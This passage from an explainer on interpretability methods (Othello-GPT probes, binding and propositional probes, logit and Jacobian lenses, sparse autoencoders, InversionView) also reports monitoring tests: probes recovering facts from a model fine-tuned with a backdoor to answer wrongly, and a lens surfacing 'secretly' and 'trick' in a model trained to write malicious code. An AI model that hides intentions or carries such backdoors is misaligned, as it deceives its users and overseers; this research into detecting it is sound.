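Each step also remains a choice from a long list, which can make training harder. Godey and Artzi trained a 576-dimensional transformer on sequences that repeat one symbol. With a vocabulary of 131,072, it failed to learn this properly at any learning rate they tried, although each symbol occurred about 300 times on average in the training text and suitable weights provably exist. They attribute this to the output layer, which must compress the training signal for the whole vocabulary into 576 numbers before passing it to the earlier layers. A linear probe on stored activations has no earlier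 layers to train, so this difficulty affects decoders but not simple probes. It doesn't always prevent training, since ordinary language models train successfully with vocabularies of similar size.

Decoders still need training data. De Cao and colleagues first trained GENRE on 9 million examples from Wikipedia, and its average score dropped to 80.0 without them. Huang and colleagues trained their decoder for the addition model on 100 million examples, each pairing an activation with the input that produced it. They could generate these automatically because the input serves as the label. Training examples for a decoder that describes activations in ordinary language can't be generated this way, because running the target model produces the activation and the input but no correct description.

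## Game boards and described scenes: splitting a large answer into small ones

Supervised probes handle a large set of possible answers best when each answer consists of a known set of small parts. An Othello board, for example, has 64 squares, and each is empty or holds a black or white disc. This allows 3⁶⁴ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, though many could never occur in a game. Nobody could train a probe with a row of weights for every pattern. But 64 probes with three answers each can express all of them, and on activations of 512 numbers they together need only 98,304 weights.

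### Reading an Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained such probes on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal next moves from 20 million randomly generated games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It is never given the board or the rules. The task is hard without them because a new disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the same colour, so a square can change colour many times. After training, only 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal. Memorization can't explain this, since a version trained without the games that start with one particular move out of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

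The labels for the probes are easy to produce, because a short program can work out the board from the moves. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7%. On the untrained network, these probes were wrong at least 25% of the time, so they probably hadn't just learned the rules of Othello themselves.

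To check whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal and missing moves. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment also worked for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 compared with 2.59).

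Small errors on the parts add up, however. If a probe is wrong on 1.7% of squares and the errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only about a third of the time.

### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes suggested that the network stores the board in some complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. They relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and measured these accuracies on the same network:

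| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

This happens because the players alternate. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", a probe for black has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, since "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A weighted sum can't reverse the meaning of one fact depending on another. A linear probe with colour labels can still recognise empty squares, but it does no better than chance on the colour of the rest. A probe that did exactly this would score about 76%, close to the 75% in the table.

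Both sets of labels have three values, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. So the number of answers made no difference here. The result depended on how the researchers chose to describe a disc, and the natural description worked less well. With the better labels, about 77% of whole boards would be correct if errors on different squares were independent.

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activation at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors per case. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors per case.

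Even so, the board probes missed things. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and Nanda and colleagues found this only because they thought to train a probe for it. In the second half of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, perhaps because it had learned shortcuts for nearly full boards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the main finding to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

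### Comparing an activation with a sentence

Othello always has the same 64 squares, but a text can introduce any number of objects and relations. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found a way to avoid storing weights for each possible statement. Their probe has three parts:

1. It turns a proposition into a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 3 green", runs this sentence through the target model and averages the activations. The result is a vector e(φ) for the proposition φ.
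2. It averages the activations at the words in the original text that mention the object in question. This gives a vector z.
3. It compares the two vectors using a trained matrix W:

score(φ, z) = e(φ)ᵀ W z

An ordinary linear probe would store a separate row of weights for each proposition φ. This probe instead computes the row, e(φ)ᵀW, from the sentence. If both vectors have d numbers, W has d² weights however many propositions there are. Someone still has to supply the propositions to compare. These could include propositions that never came up in training, though the reported tests don't isolate how well this would work.

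The researchers tested the probe on BART and T5, two language models that they had first fine-tuned on two kinds of text. Alchemy consists of instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in seven beakers. The probe scores all the possible contents of a beaker and picks the best match. TextWorld is a text adventure in which a player moves objects around, and a version of the probe with three outputs marks each proposition true, false or unknown. These are the percentages that the probe on T5 and three baselines got completely right:

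| Readout | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole scene | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always give the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Assuming that every beaker kept its original contents already gets 62.7% of them right, which makes the Alchemy result less impressive. The whole-scene scores are better evidence that T5 tracks changes, because the baselines almost never get a whole scene right. But these scores are still low, which shows that a probe can cover an enormous output space and rarely give a fully correct answer. With seven beakers, independent errors at the rate in the table would leave about 14% of scenes correct, which is roughly what happened.

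It also isn't clear how much of the error comes from the probe and how much from T5. The information the probe does find seems to affect T5's output. When the researchers spliced together activations from two texts, so that two beakers should both be empty, 75% of T5's next instructions were consistent with this, compared with at most 38% when they used either text's own activations.

This method also depends on knowing which words to read from. In Alchemy, reading a beaker's contents from the words about a different beaker barely beat always guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, though, reading an object's state from mentions of another object lowered the score by only one to three points.

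### Joining values into statements

If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, separate probes can find the two names and the two countries, but not who lives where. Researchers call this the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models keep track of who lives where partly by adding a kind of tag to each activation. If Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the activation at "Alice" is approximately a vector for the name plus a binding vector, and the activation at "Laos" is approximately a vector for the country plus a matching binding vector. Bob and Peru get a different pair. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, swapping only the two countries' binding vectors reduced accuracy on questions about who lived where from nearly 100% to between 0% and 3%, because the model now attached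 each country to the wrong person. Swapping the names' binding vectors as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to build complete statements. They worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts about two people, each with a name, a country, a job and a favourite food. Their method goes as follows:

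1. Four small linear probes, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods, read the activation at every token. Each returns a value from its list, such as "nurse", or nothing if no score passes a threshold.
2. For every country, job or food found, the method measures how well its binding vector matches that of each name in the text.
3. It joins the value to the best-matching name. If "nurse" matches "Greg" best, the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

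Measuring the match is the difficult part, because the binding vectors for a name and its country aren't identical. The researchers took a text with two people and moved the binding vectors of the two names to their midpoint, then did the same for the countries, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered small changes to the activations, adding a direction x at one name and y at its country, and making the opposite changes at the other pair. If the model's probability of a correct answer rises above one half, x and y match. Taking the second derivative of this probability with respect to x and y shows which directions match without having to test every pair. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, form what the researchers call the binding subspace. To compare two tokens, the method projects their activations into this subspace and takes a weighted inner product.

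Each of the four lists has between 14 and 60 values. Even if each had only 14, there would be about 550 million possible descriptions of two people, while the probes need at most 240 weight vectors plus the binding subspace. Adding a fifth list, say of pets, would multiply the number of descriptions but add only one small probe.

### Stories, translations and misleading instructions

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates ("Carol lives in Italy"), then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model directly, restricting its answers to the same lists. In the table, "exact" is the percentage of texts for which the output contained all six correct statements and nothing else. "Overlap" is the average percentage found by dividing the number of statements in both the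 output and the correct set by the number in at least one of them.

| Text | Probes, exact | Probes, overlap | Asking, exact | Asking, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Stories | 55 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 78 | 40 | 78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98 | 99 | 7 | 49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55 | 90 | 4 | 48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24 | 76 | 6 | 51 |
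| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 9 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

Under ordinary conditions, asking the model was at least as accurate as probing in every test, and much better at getting whole stories right. Most of the probes' errors seem to come from finding the values rather than joining them. On the Spanish stories, the food probe found the right set of foods only 58% of the time. If the four probes' errors were independent, they alone would limit exact accuracy to about 35%, and the actual figure was 26%. Joining is still essential, because replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced exact accuracy to zero even on the templates.

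The probes have a large advantage when the model answers wrongly. Starting the text with "Always answer the opposite" ruined the model's answers but hardly changed the statements the probes recovered. This is a rather easy test, because the model was openly told to give wrong answers and arguably just obeyed. Anyone who has the text could also get the facts by giving it to another model. In the backdoor test, which is closer to a hidden fault, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The probes still recovered most of the statements, but their exact accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, so the fine-tuning seems to have affected the activations too.

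A third test concerned gender stereotypes. In one text, the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, and the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The researchers checked whether the activation at "CEO" matched "male" or "female" better in the binding subspace. Both this readout and the model's own answers were more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype, though the difference was much smaller for the readout. Part of the bias therefore affects the binding, so a probe that reads the binding will also be biased.

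### How reliably probes can read bindings

The method was already noisy with three people. The binding measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swapping their binding information did change the model's answers. Later studies with longer texts suggest that binding is more complicated than a single tag.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each entity takes part in several relations, such as a person who comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. In Llama-3-8B, a linear readout of the activation at a city almost perfectly identified which entity the city belongs to, numbered by order of appearance, and which relation connects them. Two to five dimensions were enough, and the activations formed a grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation. Moving an activation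 to a different cell changed the model's answers in the expected way. This is encouraging for probes because the relation can be read from the activation, whereas Feng and colleagues had to infer it from the type of value.

However, models use more than order of appearance to retrieve the right entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that a model can also look for the group that contains the word in the question, or use a pointer from the answer to itself. A probe built around one of these three methods may fail on texts where the model relies on another.

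A probe can also decode bindings accurately without having learned a general rule. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell who does something to whom. The distinction matters for monitoring, since a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. On three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the probes reached 98% to 99% accuracy at the end of the sentence when training and test sentences used the same pairs of words, such as doctor and nurse. On pairs left out of training, accuracy at the entity's own token was 59% to 64%, where chance is 50%. At the end of the sentence it fell to 28%, well below chance, which the researchers attribute to their set-up. They used only three pairs, so each probe had two to learn from, and a wider range of examples might help. But the high scores on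 familiar words aren't evidence that a probe can read this relation in any sentence.

A probe can't recover a binding that the target model hasn't stored, and models sometimes have trouble with binding. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested models on sentences that force them to bind information about two entities at the same token. Even large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B regularly got these wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

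A model may also never represent the complete scene in one place. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts about objects being put into, removed from or moved between seven boxes. Each text ended with a question such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained 100 linear probes, one per object, on the model's activations at the last word to predict which box the object was in, if any. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes stayed below 30% accuracy on CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 12%. Another 100 probes, which predicted only whether each object was in the box being asked about, reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question specifies a box, rather than updating a representation of all the boxes throughout the text.

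Splitting the answer into small parts didn't help here, apparently because the model's activations didn't contain the full answer. The Othello result calls for some caution, since linear probes can also fail because of their labels, and the model may not organise the scene by box number. The results may differ from those of the beaker experiment partly because the models differ. BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations at the first description of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. CodeLlama processes text only from left to right, so later text can't change earlier activations.

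### Knowing the parts and how they fit together

All of these methods need someone to define the parts before training. This is easy for Othello, where the rules specify them, although even there the obvious labels were unsuitable. It is also easy for texts that researchers generate from lists. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests binding with eight entity-task pairs at once, but the probe still picks each task from a pool of 25 words.

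The rule for joining the parts is just as restrictive. Feng and colleagues use one relation for each type of value, so a country always means where someone lives and a food always means what they like to eat. If a text said that Greg refuses to eat apples, the method would presumably return LikesToEat(Greg, apples). The method also joins each detected mention to exactly one name. It could therefore produce only one of the two facts in "Greg and Laura both live in Peru", and it would still record a country mentioned in passing as the place where someone lives.

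More probes wouldn't fix these errors, which come from the form of the statements rather than the length of the lists. The grid that Dai and colleagues found could separate a person's birthplace from their current home, but only as the first and second relations in the text, so something else has to establish what each relation means. Proposition embedding is more flexible because a researcher can write "Greg refuses to eat apples" and score it like any other sentence, but the researcher has to think of that candidate first.

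Feng and colleagues expect that their approach could extend to larger worlds if researchers discover more about how models represent meaning, including roles and changes over time. The main obstacle would then be the slow work of finding out how the model represents each new kind of structure and building a rule to read it, rather than the number of possible descriptions.

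## Token vocabularies and sparse autoencoders: reading from a fixed list

Someone had to write down the parts of an answer before the board and scene probes could be trained. Two other kinds of readout need neither that work nor labels for a chosen property. Vocabulary readouts use the tokens that the target model can already output, and sparse autoencoders learn a list of directions from unlabelled activations. Both can still only return items on their list.

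### Reading an early activation as if it were the last

In 2020, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's last step, the linear classifier over its vocabulary, to activations from earlier layers and described the results in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*. This method, the logit lens, computes

LogitLens(z) = softmax(U · norm(z)).

Here z is the activation, U is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before U. The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would add to the activation. The list of 50,257 tokens needs no new labels because the model has already learned U from ordinary text.

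The results often make sense. When GPT-2 processed the text "an aut" in a scientific abstract, an early layer's top prediction completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "autoregressive". But nostalgebraist points out that the method could easily have failed. If each layer rotated the activations before doing anything else, the activations would keep all their information, but multiplying them by U would give nonsense.

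Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens does work badly on several models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer first:

TunedLens(z) = softmax(U · norm(Az + b)).

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, so the target model supplies the labels. In the version of GPT-2 with 1,600 numbers per activation, A has about 2.6 million weights, while a new output matrix for the layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues report that training a new matrix took considerably longer and often gave worse predictions. Training the lens to copy the model's output also doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the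 model hasn't learned, which reduces the problem that control tasks were designed to detect.

### Several tokens from one activation

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model GPT-J-6B predicts "New" and then "York". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well the activation at "in" alone predicts the later tokens. They compared four readouts:

- a linear map straight to the 50,400 tokens, softmax(Wz);
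- a linear map to the final activation at the later position, followed by the model's output matrix;
- inserting z into an unrelated hand-written prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and letting the model continue;
- inserting z after a prompt of ten learned vectors.

Patchscopes later used the same kind of insertion. The table shows how often each readout from layer 14 predicted the token after next (such as "York"), in percent, depending on the length of the token at which the activation was read:

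| Readout | Under 4 characters | 4 or more characters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| Linear map to the later activation | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Hand-written prompt | 21.8 | 18.0 |
| Learned prompt | 46.9 | 52.1 |

Guessing from token-pair frequencies scored 20.1%. The learned prompt did much better, reaching 95% accuracy where the model was over 90% confident. However, Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. The learned and hand-written prompts also received the correct next token, while the linear maps received only z. This can't explain the learned prompt's whole lead, since the hand-written prompts did worse than the linear maps.

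The linear map to the vocabulary shows that a long list of possible answers does little harm when the model provides the training answers. The map had 206 million weights and only 100,000 training positions, about two per token in the vocabulary, yet it did roughly as well as the other linear map, which had 17 million weights. One likely reason is that each training position supplies the model's probabilities for all 50,400 tokens rather than a single correct answer.

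### Activations with no word for their content

These readouts all decode an activation as the model's upcoming output, but the activation may instead hold information for a later part of the network to use. Binding vectors are an example, since no token means "belongs to the first pair". A vocabulary readout would still score every token and rank one highest.

A newer method finds some of the information that isn't about the next token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the final activations at the same position and all later ones, and average this effect over positions and a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer:

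J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂z

JacobianLens(z) = softmax(U · norm(Jz))

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. The tuned lens has the same form apart from b, but it is trained to match the output, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens instead ranks tokens by how strongly the activation tends to promote them now or later. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that each token's rank depends only on the inner product of the activation with one fixed direction. The Jacobian lens is therefore a linear probe with tens of thousands of possible answers, whose weights come from the target model rather than from labels.

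In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout included "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, then switched to the rest of the word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

The lens still captures only a small part of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as sums of up to about 25 of the lens's token directions, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. In another test, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next and correctly produced one. The word "adjective" appeared among the top tokens only when the question asked for the part of speech, although the model was using the property in both cases. A part-of-speech probe might well have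 found it, which is an advantage of choosing the property in advance.

A concept that takes several tokens can also be hard to recognise. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If only "photo" appears near the top, a reader can't tell whether the activation concerns photoperiodism or photography. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer words and phrases.

### Learning a list from the activations

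A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. Researchers train it to take an activation apart and rebuild it from a few directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common version, which in the notation used here is

f = ReLU(TopK(E(z − c) + b))

ẑ = Df + b′

The matrix E gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU also sets any negative scores to zero. D holds one direction per entry, and the reconstruction ẑ is the sum of the selected directions, weighted by f. The vectors c, b and b′ are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖². Another version replaces TopK with a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries' values, which also pushes most of them to zero.

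The restriction to a few entries reflects the idea that a large body of text covers many concepts but any one passage involves only a few. In practice, many entries respond to a single recognisable concept, while a language model's neurons often respond to several.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a dictionary of about 512,000 entries for GPT-4o, with 64 active at a time. Although the list is fixed, it allows around 10²⁷⁶ different sets of active entries. Training the dictionary required no labels, but it did require activations from 144 billion tokens of text.

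### Naming the entries afterwards

At first the entries have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model some texts that give the entry a high value and some that give it a low value, and ask what the high-value texts have in common. To test the name, they can have a model check other texts for the concept and measure how well its answers agree with the entry's values. Peng and colleagues list names found this way in speeches from the US Congress, such as "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn", the second of which researchers would be unlikely to train a probe for.

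Researchers therefore choose what to look for after training instead of before it. They have to decide which of the half a million entries to examine and whether to trust the entries' descriptions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an entry that identified Italian places almost perfectly, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Researchers also still choose the size of the dictionary, the number of active entries and the training text, all of which can affect which concepts get an entry.

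### Known concepts: comparison with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these entries make better inputs for a probe than the activation itself. They collected 113 datasets with yes/no labels, covering tasks such as recognising basketball players by name, front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and logical entailment. For each task, they took the last token's activation in Gemma-2-9B, ran it through an existing autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those entries. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activation, including a linear probe and an MLP.

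They then compared two imaginary researchers, one with only the five standard methods and one who could also use autoencoder probes. Each picked the method that did best on validation data and only then looked at its test score, so that autoencoders got no credit for wins that came from trying many of them and reporting the luckiest. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than the first.

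The researchers expected autoencoders to be more useful when labels were poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should have less to learn. They varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and they randomly flipped up to half the labels. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. For noisy labels, where the validation data would be unreliable, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

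They repeated the direct comparison on eight datasets whose test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being translated, and the ordinary probe generalised better. One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best entry scored 0.99 on English examples, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on French ones, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The entry was mostly about English, which was not clear from its name, "mentions of living rooms".

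Peng and colleagues explain the generally weaker results by noting that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation. The entries might still present the information in a more convenient form, but in these tests any such benefit was too small to make up for the lost information.

Autoencoders had one success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An entry that responded to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and the sentences where it did often really were ungrammatical. On the examples that a panel of three language models judged mislabelled, this single entry was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. However, an ordinary probe could also have revealed the labelling problem.

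### Results that depend on the comparison

The method does better when it combines entries across the whole text, but much of the gain disappears against probes that also use the whole text. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, taking each entry's highest value over all tokens raised the autoencoder's win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. These wins were against probes that used only the last token, and the win rate fell to 8.7% once the researchers added ordinary probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

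Tillman and Mossing got more favourable results with GPT-4o. Their pooled autoencoder probes generally beat ordinary last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, but did worse on the sentiment of film reviews when there were few labels. The autoencoder probes also transferred worse in two of four tests on shifted data. Tillman and Mossing didn't test an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to attend to, so their results don't contradict the 8.7% figure. They also found that they could more simply ask the model about the property in a prompt and then probe the last token. This needed fewer labels and generalised well, but required more computation for every text.

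The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against attributing all the disagreement between such studies to pooling, because the studies also differ in their classifiers, baselines and choice of entries.

Tests on real language models may also be unfair to autoencoders, because nobody knows which concepts the models really use. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The experiment trained probes for 4,096 features at once, which was feasible because the artificial data included a correct label for each one.

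Better ways of finding the entries may close the gap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that, on real activations, autoencoder entries tied with raw activations at 92.21. A slower method that searches for the best combination of entries separately for each activation scored 92.38. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that the autoencoder's quick encoding step is part of the problem.

An ordinary probe therefore remains the sensible default for a known property with labels. Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from testing autoencoders on the wrong task, one in which the researcher specifies the concept in advance. They think autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't specified, such as those in news headlines that predict engagement. A probe can't find these until someone proposes candidates to test.

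### Concepts without a sentence

A set of active entries has the same binding problem as separate probes for names and countries, and the weights don't help because they only give the strength of each entry. A dictionary could have a separate entry for every combination of person and country, but then the list would grow as fast as it did for the pairs of three-digit numbers. It could also have entries for the binding vectors, but a reader would still need to know how to match these with the people and countries. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes do this matching with a hand-built rule.

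A ranked list of tokens also doesn't show how the tokens relate to each other. In a model that Gurnee and colleagues describe as disposed to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens returned "secretly" and "trick". A reader who knows about the model's training can guess that it intends to trick its user, but the same words could appear if the model suspected the user of trying to trick it. Future Lens can return a phrase such as "Back to the Future", but this is a prediction of what the model will write, not a description of what the activation represents.

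## InversionView: sampling the inputs that share an activation

A complete input shows how its parts fit together, which a list of tokens or dictionary entries doesn't. InversionView, a generative readout that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, interprets an activation by collecting inputs that produce nearly the same one. The activation contains the information those inputs have in common and leaves out or barely reflects whatever varies among them.

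Suppose an activation hardly changes when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", but changes a lot when "John" becomes "Mary". The activation then gives later layers the subject's name, but no information about leave or dogs. A researcher who reads a dozen sentences with nearly the same activation can see that they all have John as the subject, even without having suspected that the activation encoded the name.

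### The ε-preimage

Two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so the definition needs a tolerance. Let x_q be the input under study, f the function that maps an input to its activation at a chosen place in the target model, and z_q = f(x_q). The ε-preimage of z_q is

B(z_q) = {x in X : D(f(x), z_q) ≤ ε}.

X is the set of inputs considered, D measures distance, and ε is the largest distance that counts as "nearly the same". An input has an activation at every token position, and the method normally uses the position where the distance is smallest.

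Huang and colleagues use two distances:

normalised Euclidean distance = ‖z − z_q‖ / ‖z_q‖

cosine distance = 1 − (z · z_q) / (‖z‖ ‖z_q‖)

Normalised Euclidean distance divides by the length of z_q because activations have different lengths in different layers. Cosine distance compares only directions. The same ε is much looser with cosine distance. For two activations of equal length, the square of the normalised Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a normalised Euclidean distance of about 0.45.

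### From one activation to many inputs

Nobody can search through all possible texts for members of the ε-preimage, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose them:

1. They run the target model on many inputs and store activations together with the inputs that produced them.
2. They train the decoder to reproduce each input from its activation, one token at a time.
3. They give the decoder the activation under study and sample several hundred inputs.
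4. They run each sample through the target model and measure how far its activation is from the original.
5. They look for what the samples within ε share and the samples outside don't.

For the smaller target models, the decoder is a two-layer transformer with six extra MLP layers, which process the activation along with a learned vector that marks where it came from. The decoder then attends to their output alongside the tokens generated so far. Because the vector identifies the source, one decoder can handle activations from many places in the target model, up to 157 in these experiments.

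The decoder is trained to recover the exact original input, so its samples tend to be too similar to the original. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports near-perfect recovery from the full set of Llama 3's activations for a text, but that would not help here, because a copy of the input doesn't show which other inputs share the activation. To get more variety, Huang and colleagues raise the sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, and add random noise to the activation before decoding.

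Many of the proposals fail the check in step 4. At the ordinary temperature of 1, an average of 88.6% passed for the addition model but only 36.0% for the largest model. These failures do little harm because the researchers can see which samples failed. A powerful decoder is also less of a worry than a powerful probe, which may have learned part of the task by itself, because the target model determines which of the decoder's samples count.

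### A count without its letter

In the first case study, Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count letters. Given the string "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", for example, it has to output 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It was right on 99.53% of held-out strings.

InversionView set ε to 0.1, using normalised Euclidean distance, and traced a string in which the letter to count, "g", occurred three times. After the first layer's attention, the activation at the "g" behind the bar clearly encoded the letter, since "g" was the letter to count in all the samples within ε. The count was still imprecise, and two strings with four copies of the letter were closer to the original than one with three. After the first layer's MLP, only strings with three copies were within ε, and those with four were much further away. In the second layer, attention copies the result to the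 colon. The samples there still had a count of three, but the letter could now also be "c" or "m".

The MLP made the count more precise, and the next layer removed most of the information about the letter, which the model no longer needed. A probe might still have recovered the letter at the colon, because some of that information remained.

To check this reading, the researchers used activation patching. They changed one letter before the bar, which changed the correct count, and saved the activations from the new string. They then ran the model on the original string with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones, and measured how far its output shifted from favoring the old count to favoring the new one. Replacing either the first layer's attention output at the target letter or the second layer's attention output at the colon was enough alone to produce the full shift. After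 one replacement, adding the other had almost no further effect, as expected if the count travels along a single path through both places.

However, this test could only detect information that differed between the two strings. When the researchers used pairs that also differed in length and in their letters, other activations mattered too. The model was using the string's length as a rough clue, since longer strings tend to contain more copies of each letter. The samples for the colon had roughly the same length as the original, but this is easy to overlook when comparing letters and counts.

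### A missing carry

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to their three-digit addition model, which was correct on 98.01% of held-out sums. The first digit of the answer depends on the two hundreds digits and on whether the tens digits carry over.

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and produce separate outputs. In the first layer, three of the four heads at the equals sign encoded one or both hundreds digits, and the fourth encoded the tens digits. In one example, the samples for a head all had 6 and 8 as their hundreds digits, in either order, with any digits in the other places. The model had discarded the order, which doesn't matter for addition.

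The samples also show whether the model stores two digits separately or only as a sum. For an addition problem with the hundreds digits 2 and 5, one head's samples all had these two digits, and inputs with other pairs that add up to 7 had distant activations. In the samples for another activation, the tens digits varied (7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 1 and 8) but always added up to 9.

Huang and colleagues found this sum-only encoding only when the tens digits add up to 9, the case in which the ones digits determine whether there is a carry to the hundreds. In 347 + 256, for example, the ones digits carry 1 to the tens, which brings the tens to 10 and changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6. But the samples showed no reliable route for information about the ones digits to reach the equals sign.

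The model's mistakes fit this reading, since they all occurred on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. These make up a tenth of all sums, and the model's accuracy on held-out ones was 80.06%, which gives an overall error rate of about 2%. This is probably the best result in the paper, because it links a gap found inside the model to a specific kind of wrong answer. The model still beat the 50% expected by chance on these sums, and some activations contained imprecise information about the ones digits.

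Patching supported the rest of the account. Changing the hundreds digits had an effect through the heads that seemed to carry them, but not through the head for the tens digits. Across all the answer digits, no activation outside the predicted routes accounted for more than 5.92% of the total effect.

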